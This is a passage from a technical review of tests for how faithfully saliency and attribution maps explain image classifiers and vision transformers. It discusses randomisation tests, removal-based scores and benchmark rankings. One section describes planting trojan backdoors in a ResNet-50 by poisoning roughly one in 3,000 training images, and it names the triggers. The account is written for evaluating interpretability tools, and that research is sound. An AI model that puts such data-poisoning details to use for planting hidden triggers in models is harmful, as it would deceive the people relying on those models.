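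The test can still detect a method that gives the same map for every network on every task. Passing it is weak evidence that a method is faithful, and when two methods pass, a higher score is little reason to think one is more faithful than the other.

### Randomising a vision transformer

Attention rollout and raw attention both fail the first step of the randomisation test by definition. This step randomises the layer that produces the logits, which neither method uses, so both maps stay exactly the same even though the model's labels are now meaningless. The maps cannot distinguish between classes for the same reason.

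The next step randomises the last transformer layer. Raw attention from that layer then loses everything the layer had learned. Rollout changes much less, because only one of the 12 matrices it multiplies in ViT-B/16 is different. Small random weights make the attention nearly equal across all tokens, but half of the class token's row represents the skip connection and does not change. Half of the new map is therefore the class token's rollout map from the first 11 layers, and the other half is roughly an average over all tokens' maps.

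Maps from HiT, a vision transformer variant with its own method of producing them, did better on this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that they had little similarity to the originals after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because noise also does well on the test.

### Planted triggers

Planting a fault gives a more specific right answer than randomising the weights, because researchers then know which part of the image the map should highlight. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a behaviour that a particular trigger in the image sets off. They planted the trojans by altering or relabelling about one in 3,000 training images for each patch or style trojan and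 about one in 1,500 for each natural-feature trojan.

| Type of trojan | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object naturally present in the image | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any image, and the other half worked only on images of one class. Training the network on the altered data lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

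To test attribution maps, Casper and colleagues used only the patch trojans, since a patch has a definite location. They applied 16 methods from Captum, a software library for attribution, to the ResNet-50 and to a VGG-19, an older convolutional network with the same patch trojans. For 100 images containing a patch, they measured the correlation between each map and a mask with 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere. They also scored a simple edge detector the same way.

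Most of the methods did little or no better than the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output, beat it consistently. The plain gradient and four methods that alter the input did modestly better on average, but Integrated Gradients did not. Casper and colleagues name nine of the ten gradient-based methods they used, and SmoothGrad is not one of the nine. Both networks were convolutional, so the benchmark also provides no evidence on attention maps.

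The poor result for Integrated Gradients may come partly from the measure. The maps could contain scores from −1 to 1, and positive and negative scores inside the patch cancel in the correlation. If half of the patch's pixels scored 1, the other half −1 and the rest of the image 0, the correlation with the footprint would be zero, even though the map highlighted only the trigger. Researchers often use absolute values for the plain gradient, which avoids this problem.

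A faithful map need not cover the whole trigger patch, because the network might recognise the smiley by its eyes and mouth alone. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or about 8% of the area. If the network used only a quarter of the patch, a map that evenly highlighted exactly that quarter would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the full patch. The benchmark therefore measures how well a map locates the trigger, which is a good but imperfect substitute for faithfulness. The comparison with the edge detector is still damaging, because the edge detector does not use the network at all.

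#### Finding a trigger without an example

Even this test gave the attribution methods a large advantage, because every image already contained the trigger. Without such an image, an investigator can't use an attribution map to find the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine feature synthesis tools, which produce images or find image patches that push the network towards a chosen label. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People succeeded no more than half of the time with any of the tools, and none of the tools worked in general for the style trojans.

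Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report other researchers' results on the same network. With the best tool in the earlier study, people had found the right answer 49% of the time. One team, Yun and colleagues, beat this by training an image generator to produce patches that cause the planted error.

The competition also included four secret trojans triggered by natural objects. Two of the five entries, Nicolson's TextCAVs and one from Yun and colleagues, identified all four triggers. Two others identified three, and the last identified one. TextCAVs measures how sensitive a network is to a concept described in words, and looks for concepts that affect the trojaned network but not a clean one. That comparison helps a lot, but many investigators will not have a clean copy of the network they want to check.

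By then, at least one tool had helped people find each patch and natural-feature trojan in the original set, but the style trojans remained very hard to identify. They would also be hard to see on an attribution map. If an elephant-skin texture covers the whole image, a faithful map may highlight pixels everywhere without showing that the model is responding to the texture.

### Spurious cues in the training data

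Spurious cues are closer to the faults that worry practitioners, since a model can learn them by accident from ordinary data. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created a spurious-cue fault and three other faults, then compared the maps from faulty and sound models.

| Fault | How the researchers created it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put all birds on sky and all dogs on bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
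| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Maps of mislabelled images looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Lost weights | Randomised a VGG-16 from the top down | Guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other data | Maps often looked like those of a network trained on clothing |

For the background fault, the researchers first confirmed that the model had learned to rely on backgrounds by showing that it classified pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy. They then compared each map with a mask that gave all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The average similarity (SSIM) was 0.62 for the plain gradient, 0.63 for SmoothGrad and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, which they considered moderate.

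Squared SmoothGrad scored 0.06 on this comparison, and VarGrad 0.08. These low scores are probably due more to the measure than to the methods, because squaring concentrates a map on a few strong pixels, which makes it look very different from an even mask. A second mask, weighted by the method's own map of the background without an animal, raised these two scores to 0.89 and 0.98. But this mask favours any method that produces the same pattern on a background every time, so a high score does not prove that the map is faithful.

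The maps could hardly be expected to reveal wrong training labels, because the network may use the same parts of a dog picture to remember it whether the label is "dog" or "bird". Across all methods, the SSIM between maps from the correctly and incorrectly labelled versions was between 0.73 and 0.99.

For the unfamiliar images, visual similarity was misleading. Maps from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet had an SSIM with the right network's maps of 0.46 for SmoothGrad and 0.67 for Integrated Gradients, but the pixel rankings were essentially uncorrelated. A program could detect a difference that a person would miss, although this experiment does not show that it could be used as a warning.

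### When the investigator does not know the cue

In the background experiment, the researchers knew which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the cue is unknown. They used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and the cue they added to a single class was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

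Each model was tested by adding the cue to images that it had not already assigned to the cue's class. A model counted as spurious if more than 85% of these images then switched to that class. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every cue and class. This check makes the comparison much more informative because it confirms that one model relies on the cue and the other does not.

They compared maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation in three situations:

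- **The cue is known and present.** The maps could reveal the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blurred background.
- **The cue is unknown and absent from the images examined.** Maps from the spurious and normal models were too similar to show reliably which model was faulty.
- **The cue is present but the model does not use it.** The maps were prone to highlight it anyway, which would raise a false alarm.

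The second result arises partly because a map can highlight only what is in the image. If a hand X-ray has no hospital tag, there are no tag pixels to highlight. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag in the horse pictures because some of those pictures contained it. An investigator who examines the original training images could find a spurious signal in the same way. Someone who has only images without the signal can detect the problem only if the spurious model also treats the rest of the picture differently from a normal model.

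One likely cause of the false alarms from Integrated Gradients is that the method multiplies gradients by the input. With a black baseline, a bright tag on a dark X-ray can show up on the map even if the gradients there are small.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. SmoothGrad did not help participants detect a cue they had not been told about. Even when they were warned about the cue, only a method that tests named concepts helped, and only if the cue was visible.

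#### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that the 2022 measures could not show how much information the maps contain. To check this, they made artificial heat maps, including ideal ones that marked exactly the planted stripe and others that were pure noise. When they compared spurious and normal models on images without the cue, the SSIM was almost the same for the ideal maps (0.991) as for the noise (0.996).

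The constant C in Binder and colleagues' formula probably explains why noise could score 0.996 when Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM close to zero for random images. If the scores in both maps vary little compared with C, the factor is close to 1 even when the maps are unrelated. SSIM values from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers scaled their maps the same way.

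Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human investigator with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple synthetic images. They trained the classifier on heat maps from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell which of the remaining 60 models were spurious. On a dataset of simple shapes, its accuracy was 80% for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

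Even on images without the stripe, its accuracy was 90% for the affected class and 69% for other classes. The maps therefore contained traces of the fault that people often cannot see.

This does not quite contradict Adebayo and colleagues, because the classifier had learned from 140 models whose faults were already labelled. An investigator facing an unknown cue has no such examples on which to train a classifier. The experiment shows that the explanations contain information about the fault, but not how to extract it without knowing the fault in advance.

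### Synthetic objects and the limits of planted faults

Synthetic images allow researchers to control whole objects as well as single cues. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth created *FunnyBirds* (2023), a dataset for testing explanations part by part, and used it to test convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A computer draws each bird from separate parts, so it can redraw the bird without its beak and leave the rest of the picture intact. The change in the logit shows how much the beak mattered, and a faithful map should assign the beak a matching share of the importance. Redrawing avoids the black holes left by covering part of a photograph, but the birds are far simpler than real ones, and the test works only on networks trained on them.

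Planted faults have a similar limitation. Training with altered images tends to produce an unusually strong link between the trigger and the label, and Casper and colleagues warn that finding a planted fault, or trojan, may be much easier than finding a real one. The patches in their benchmark changed the label more than nine times out of ten. A natural cue may change the label in only a few difficult pictures, or work in combination with several others.

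A method that finds a planted patch may still miss a natural fault, partly because planted cues are usually compact and easy to name, which suits a heat map. The padding in the aeroplane pictures was less conspicuous, and Lapuschkin and colleagues missed it when they inspected their heat maps. If the measure is fair, failure to find a planted patch is more informative than success, since a method that cannot locate a large, vivid patch is unlikely to do better with something subtle.

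## Tests that remove parts of the image

To test a map without planting a fault, researchers can remove the pixels with the highest scores and check whether the network's output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by hand when they cut the source tag out of the horse pictures. The test works on any classifier and any photograph, but the removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which method performs best.

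### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the usual version of the test in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The result is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction removed. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels back in the same order, so a large area is good.

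For example, suppose the toy classifier that scores "boat" as min(hull + sail, 1) is given a picture in which a full hull, a full sail, water and sky each fill a quarter of the image.

| Order of removal | Score after removing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 parts | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, sail, water, sky | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Hull, water, sail, sky | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
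| Water, sky, hull, sail | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

The map in the second row ranks the water above the sail. Its deletion area is worse than the first map's, because the score cannot fall until both the hull and the sail are gone. Its insertion area is just as good, because the hull alone brings the score back to 1. So deletion favours maps that rank all the evidence highly, while insertion favours maps that put enough evidence at the top to restore the score. Both tests use only the order of a map's values, so a map that gives the hull 0.51 and the water 0.49 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

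### Unfamiliar images

The main objection is that an image with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the image looks strange, even if the missing pixels did not matter.

In one example from *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed pixels from a photograph of a linnet and measured the probability that a base-sized vision transformer gave to "linnet". They ordered the pixels by Chefer and colleagues' relevance method, by raw attention and by random numbers. With all three orders, the probability had dropped by more than 0.9 by the time 30% of the pixels were gone and then hardly changed, so the random map also got a high score.

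Patches make this problem worse for maps with fine detail. In ViT-B/16, each patch has 256 pixels. Removing a random 10% of all pixels takes about 26 from every patch, while removing the top 10% of patches removes about 20 whole patches and leaves the other 176 untouched. Both remove about the same number of pixels, but they damage the network's input very differently.

### ROAR: retraining after removal

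Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to answer the objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", takes these steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with an average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
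3. Train a new network from scratch on each version.
4. Measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way. The lower the accuracy, the more useful the removed pixels were.

The new network has seen filled-in pixels throughout its training, so they are no longer unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on two smaller datasets, one of food and one of birds, and compared each method with removing pixels at random. Even with 90% of the pixels removed at random, the retrained network reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 77% on whole images.

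The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than chance at finding useful pixels. Averaging their scores over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not fix this. But when the scores were squared before averaging, removing the highest-scoring pixels lowered accuracy far more than removing random ones. VarGrad also did well.

Squared SmoothGrad includes the variance that VarGrad computes, so the success of both methods suggests that the variance matters most. The network may still use pixels whose slopes cancel out in the ordinary average.

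These results carried a lot of weight at the time, but they come from convolutional networks and there are serious objections to the test itself:

- **It tests a different network.** Suppose a classifier relies on the hull and ignores the water. If we remove the hull from every picture, a new network can learn to use the water instead, and its accuracy may barely fall. The map was right about the original network but does badly on ROAR.
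- **The gaps can reveal the label.** Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) raised this problem in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If a map outlines each boat exactly, removal leaves a grey silhouette of a boat, which the new network can learn to recognise. A precise map could then do worse than a vague one. Their alternative fills each gap with a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels and does not need retraining.
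- **It is expensive.** Five removal levels require at least five full training runs for every method.

### Removing one group at a time

Wu and colleagues kept the original network and changed how they removed the pixels. In a deletion test, the lowest-scoring pixels go last, when the image is already ruined, so their own effect is hard to see. Wu and colleagues' score, called SaCo, works as follows:

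1. Rank the pixels by their scores and split them into equal groups, usually ten.
2. Add up the map's scores within each group.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, leave the rest intact, and record how much the probability of the predicted class falls.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total on the map also caused at least as large a fall, add the difference between the two totals. Otherwise subtract it.
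5. Divide the result by the sum of all the differences, ignoring their signs.

SaCo ranges from −1 to 1. Unlike deletion, it uses the size of the map's scores as well as their order, so a large mistaken difference between scores lowers the result more than a small one.

Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three vision transformers. The table gives their ImageNet averages for 5, 10 and 20 groups. LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, and ATTCAT is another method designed for transformers.

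| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance method | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Partial LRP | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
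| Conservative LRP | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A random map scored close to zero on all three datasets in the study, as it should, because its groups differ only by chance. On older measures of the deletion type, the random map sometimes beat established methods, including Chefer and colleagues' relevance method. (Faithfulness correlation, a removal score in some of the benchmarks discussed next, also fails to separate methods.)

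The older measures also ranked Integrated Gradients inconsistently. It ranked best on the three that removed the highest-scoring pixels first and worst on the one that removed the lowest-scoring pixels first. Scattered removal could explain both results. If an Integrated Gradients map is fine-grained, removing either its top or its bottom pixels damages nearly every patch, which makes the map look good in the first kind of test and bad in the second.

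Adding the class gradient helped attention maps more than combining layers did. Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.18, and the gradient raised this to 0.38. Combining all layers without the gradient gave 0.25, and doing both gave 0.46. We would expect this, since rollout and raw attention by definition ignore the class.

The order among the weaker methods is less certain. Integrated Gradients ranks below raw attention with 5 or 10 groups but above it with 20. Wu and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad.

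SaCo can also fail when either of two cues is enough for the model. In the boat example, removing only the hull or only the sail leaves the model's score at 1, so no single removal has any effect. Step 4 counts ties as agreement, so any map with unequal scores would get the maximum SaCo score of 1, even one that ranked the sky first. Exact ties are rare in real networks, but a photograph often contains several cues that can replace one another, and removing them one at a time will underestimate the importance of each. Deletion can detect such cues because it eventually removes them together.

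### New methods and their competitors

Most recent removal results come from papers that introduce a new method and compare it with older ones. One example is Wróbel and colleagues' DAVE (2026), which shifts and rotates the image and treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The gradient therefore excludes the effect of small image changes on attention, which Wróbel and colleagues regard as a source of instability. DAVE averages over 50 altered copies and multiplies the result by the image.

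The deletion test used to evaluate DAVE sets pixels to zero, starting with the least important, so a good map keeps the probability high for longer. The test compared DAVE with methods including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LeGrad and AttnLRP. DAVE's curves were among the flattest on all four transformers tested. The paper plots the curves but doesn't report the areas under them, so the size of DAVE's lead is hard to judge.

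The paper's numerical results come from tests of localisation. One test puts four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measures the share of the map's positive score that falls in the correct quarter. A map with its positive score spread evenly would get 25%. Another test measures the share that falls inside the labelled box around an object in an ordinary photograph.

| Method | Grid, ViT-B/16 | Grid, DINO | Box, ViT-B/16 |
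|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 34% | 33% | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40% | 37% | 59% |
| LeGrad | 48% | 29% | 80% |
| AttnLRP | 58% | 37% | 61% |
| DAVE | 60% | 51% | 79% |

AttnLRP's large lead over Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16 almost disappears on DINO, a transformer trained without labels, to which Wróbel and colleagues added a simple classifier. So the ranking depends on how the network was trained. The grid test shows whether a map can separate one class from another, but a map could do this well and still highlight the wrong features within the correct quarter of the grid.

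Wróbel and colleagues may also put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage by keeping only the positive scores, since the negative scores may cover much of the object. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer ImageNet maps by using the scores' absolute values.

#### Removing patches in both directions

Su and Luo (2026) report faithfulness scores for their method, BiCAM, in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. BiCAM multiplies each attention weight by the effect of the corresponding value vector on the class logit, then adds up the results over the last eight of the 12 layers. It keeps negative attribution scores, so the map can show evidence against a class.

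The test sets the 196 patches of each image to zero one by one, once starting with the most important patch and once starting with the least important. The faithfulness score is the area under the least-important-first curve minus the area under the most-important-first curve. This design is sensible because both orders remove the same number of patches at every step, and a random ranking would score about zero.

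| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes per image | COCO, two classes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| LRP | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

AGCAM also combines attention with class gradients. BiCAM's lead over it on ImageNet is small, and AGCAM does slightly better on the half of the test that removes important patches first. Rollout trails the other methods by much more, reaching 70% of BiCAM's score on ImageNet but only 32% on VOC, where each image contains two classes. Rollout's map ignores the class, so it can still highlight useful patches when an image has one main object, but it ranks the patches identically for both classes in a VOC image.

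Su and Luo chose BiCAM's settings by trying several on VOC, one of the test datasets. They report no similar search for the comparison methods. They also chose the settings for localisation rather than faithfulness, which is how well the map predicts the effect of removing patches. A softer version of the attention weights raised the faithfulness score from 0.46 to 0.49 but lowered the map's overlap with the labelled object from 0.37 to 0.21.

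The same imbalance affects much of this literature, where researchers usually tune their own method but run older ones at default settings. Wróbel and colleagues studied how much rotation and noise suited their own method, but they use default settings for the comparison methods unless they state otherwise. This matters a lot for SmoothGrad because the best noise level varies from image to image. A new method that beats SmoothGrad at default settings might not beat a well-tuned version.

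In *BEE*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024) adapt the map to the test. Their method learns which kind of reference image (black, blurred, random noise and so on) gives the best result on a chosen measure. It then makes many maps for each photograph and keeps the one with the highest score. They are open about this, and argue that different measures favour different references. If so, a high score partly shows that the map and the test represent missing information in similar ways.

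In an image of a black ball on a white background, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns zero attribution to the ball. A deletion test that fills removed regions with black supports this result, because blackening the ball changes nothing. If the test fills them with white instead, the ball disappears, and the same map may look badly wrong.

### Are maps close to the network's own computation more faithful?

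Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared how faithful explanations are for networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They expected rollout on a vision transformer to be more faithful than Grad-CAM on two convolutional networks and a Swin transformer, because rollout uses the attention matrices that carry information through a vision transformer, whereas Grad-CAM estimates importance from gradients.

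RISE was also tested on all four networks to separate the effect of the map from that of the network. RISE covers parts of the image with 4,000 random masks and gives high scores to regions that tend to be visible when the class probability is high. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The table shows the deletion areas for 198 wafers per network, where lower is better.

| Network and its usual map | Gaps set to zero | Gaps blurred | RISE map, gaps set to zero |
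|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Small Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

When the researchers set the gaps to zero, rollout did much better than Grad-CAM. All four networks reacted in much the same way when RISE was used on each, which suggests that the difference came from the maps rather than the networks. But Grad-CAM was a weak baseline. On the two convolutional networks, it highlighted almost the same corner of every wafer. On the Swin transformer, its map had only 2 by 2 cells, compared with 16 by 16 for rollout. Rollout's advantage may come as much from resolution as from how closely it follows the network's computation.

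Rollout's lead also disappeared when Jia and colleagues blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero. They argue that zero is better for wafers because it represents empty background, whereas a compact defect may still be recognisable after blurring. That is reasonable, but it means the result may not carry over to photographs, where no colour represents empty space.

RISE beat every other map in the zero-filling test, so the maps that follow the network's computation most closely were not the most faithful. However, RISE has an advantage in this test because its own masks also set pixels to zero.

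Results differed again on a second dataset, photographs of manufactured objects and materials, where the networks only had to classify each item as defective or not. Rollout now had the worst deletion area of the usual maps, 0.77, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for Grad-CAM, yet it overlapped best with the labelled defects. RISE also did badly, with areas from 0.66 to 0.94. One likely reason is that a blacked-out patch in a photograph of a metal part looks like a defect. Removing the real defect would then leave the network's prediction unchanged, so the test could not show that the map had found it. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a combination of network, map and filling, which seems right.

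### A check on vision-language models

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check on whether the methods rank in the same order when applied to models that answer questions about images in words. They had Qwen3-VL-8B answer each question, then removed or restored image patches and measured how likely the model was to produce the same answer. Because they removed whole patches, scattered pixels could not distort the comparison.

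AttnLRP beat rollout on deletion in all six sets of questions, with an average area of 0.38 against 0.41. On insertion, each method won three sets, and their averages were almost identical, at 0.58 and 0.59. Yuan and colleagues' own method, VTRACE, beat both on every set, but its inventors again ran the test. Unlike in Su and Luo's results, rollout was not clearly worse here than a gradient-based method. The tasks differ too much to say why, but rollout's inability to single out a class may matter less when the output is a whole written response.

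## Benchmarks of location, stability and cost on the same networks

Removal tests from different studies are hard to compare, partly because the networks and images differ. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues avoided this problem by running 13 existing methods on the same eight networks. They report using a fixed set of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Each map explains the class the network predicted.

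The benchmark includes one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and one transformer of the original design, ViT-B/16. The other six networks (Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and two sizes of EfficientViT) are later designs that change how attention works or mix it with convolution. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients run on all eight. Attention rollout and AttnLRP have results only for ViT-B/16, because the later designs lack the class token that rollout uses, and AttnLRP has no published rules for their kinds of attention.

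### Four maps of the same transformer

The benchmark measures location, stability, concentration and cost:

- Pointing Game: find the highest-scoring pixel in each map and count a hit if it lies inside the box around the labelled object. The score is the share of images with a hit. A random pixel scores 0.61.
- Max-Sensitivity: alter the image slightly, compute the map again, and record how far it moved. The benchmark does this three times per image and keeps the largest change. A score of 0 means that the map stayed the same, and there is no upper limit.
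- Sparseness: compute the Gini coefficient of the map's scores, a measure better known from income statistics. It is 0 if all pixels have the same score and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of it.
- Time: milliseconds per map on one graphics processor.

| Map of ViT-B/16 | Pointing Game (higher is better) | Max-Sensitivity (lower is steadier) | Sparseness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 21 ms, average of all networks |
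| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 480 ms, average of all networks |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 41 ms, ViT-B/16 only |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 57 ms, ViT-B/16 only |

SmoothGrad and AttnLRP located objects about equally well, while Integrated Gradients and rollout did barely better than choosing a pixel at random. Rollout was by far the most stable. None of these columns measures faithfulness.

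### Why the box flatters every method

A random pixel does well in the Pointing Game because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. The objects cover only 18%, so more than two thirds of the area inside the boxes is background. A map can therefore score a hit even if it peaks on background, such as the water beside a boat.

Objects in ImageNet tend to be large and central. In *HiLRP*, which proposes a rival method, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (September 2026) report that a fixed blob in the middle of the image gets the maximum score in the Pointing Game. The blob uses neither the image nor the network.

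The game also uses only the highest pixel of each map. This probably helps SmoothGrad, because the highest pixel in a grainy map can be almost anywhere, and averaging removes many isolated peaks. On ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad scored 0.85 and the plain gradient scored 0.65.

For a stricter test, Nishankar and colleagues measured what share of a map's total score falls within the object's outline. A map with the same score everywhere would get 18%. On ViT-B/16, the plain gradient got 30%, SmoothGrad 40% and Grad-CAM 56%. No method exceeded 60% on any network. Grad-CAM had a perfect Pointing Game score on three networks, but its share within the outline on those networks was only 51% to 60%.

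This changes the methods' ranking as well as their scores. Grad-CAM looks like the best method on most of the networks under the Pointing Game, but VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight when the outlines are used. The researchers did not compute this stricter score for Integrated Gradients, rollout or AttnLRP, so three of the four maps in the table have only the lenient score.

### Why a steady map can be empty

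A method that returned the same uniform grey map for every photograph would have a Max-Sensitivity of 0 but explain nothing. Rollout's map of ViT-B/16 is close to uniform. Its sparseness is 0.13, the same as that of a map whose scores are spread evenly between 0.45 and 1. As in the earlier example with two patches, rollout tends to even out the scores, so a small change to the photograph changes the map little. This stability is not a merit here because the map does not reliably pick out what matters, and its peak falls on the object hardly more often than a random pixel does.

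The other methods show the same link on this network. The three methods with the steadiest maps for ViT-B/16, rollout, RISE and SmoothGrad, also have the three flattest. SmoothGrad locates objects far better than rollout, so its map does contain information about where objects are. But some of its steadiness may come from spreading its scores widely.

An unstable map can still be informative. On Swin-B, VarGrad put slightly more of its score on the object than SmoothGrad did (39% against 37%), even though its Max-Sensitivity was more than 100 times higher (73.5 against 0.64). A few extreme images produced most of that 73.5. Smilkov and colleagues also found that a network's gradients can change with tiny amounts of noise, and when they do, an accurate map of those gradients has to change too.

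Comparing SmoothGrad with the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients is more useful, because all three methods start from the same gradients. SmoothGrad was the most stable of the three on all eight networks. Its scores ran from 0.24 to 0.70 (lower is more stable), compared with 0.77 to 2.69 for the plain gradient and 0.86 to 1.75 for Integrated Gradients. This agrees with the proof that averaging over noisy copies of an image limits how fast a map can change.

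Stability scores also depend on how a method is implemented. Grad-CAM's Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main results, but 0.27 when the same researchers repeated the measurement on 100 images with their own simpler version of Grad-CAM. This sevenfold difference is larger than most of the differences between methods in the benchmark.

### Running times

The benchmark lists 21 ms for SmoothGrad and 32 ms for the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of an image, so even with one copy it cannot be faster than a single plain gradient. Nishankar and colleagues do not give the number of copies they used. Something other than the methods must have affected the times, such as start-up time or how the software batches the images.

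The gap between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients is doubtful for the same reason. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* used 25 copies for SmoothGrad and 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, so Integrated Gradients should take about twice as long, but the listed times differ by a factor of 23. Rollout needs no backward pass, yet its listed time is twice SmoothGrad's. This may be partly because SmoothGrad's average includes networks smaller than ViT-B/16.

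Until someone repeats the measurements, it is safer to count passes through the network:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 25 copies | 25 | 25 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |

The largest differences in the benchmark are probably real. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered images, took 1.5 seconds, and RISE took 0.7. These slow methods did no better overall on the Pointing Game than the fast ones.

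### Do rankings carry over to other networks?

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether methods that do well on one network also do well on another. They ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each network and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of networks. The correlations averaged 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings and random rankings would average 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was only 0.17.

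Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 0.93 on ViT-B/16, but only 0.55 on the larger EfficientViT, where a random pixel would have done better. The researchers suggest that EfficientViT's linear attention spreads information so evenly over the image that Grad-CAM forms a sharp peak in the wrong place. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much across the image as Swin's. But the networks also range from about 9 to 88 million weights, so the benchmark can't fully separate the effects of design and size.

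The figure of 0.35 probably understates how consistent the rankings are across networks. On MobileViT, nine of the 11 methods scored between 0.88 and 0.92, so their order is largely due to chance, which lowers MobileViT's correlation with every other network.

An average over all methods can also hide a consistent order between two of them. SmoothGrad scored higher than Integrated Gradients on all eight networks, by 0.02 to 0.28. SmoothGrad also had the best average rank for location, but the benchmark's formal test distinguished it only from the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the image, not from Integrated Gradients. With just eight networks, the test can detect only very large differences in rank. It also requires results on every network, which excludes rollout and AttnLRP.

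### A faithfulness score that measured chance

For faithfulness, the benchmark uses a score called faithfulness correlation, which works like this:

1. Choose 224 pixels at random, replace them and record how much the class output falls.
2. Add up the map's scores for those pixels.
3. Repeat this 20 times for each image and calculate the correlation between the falls and the sums.

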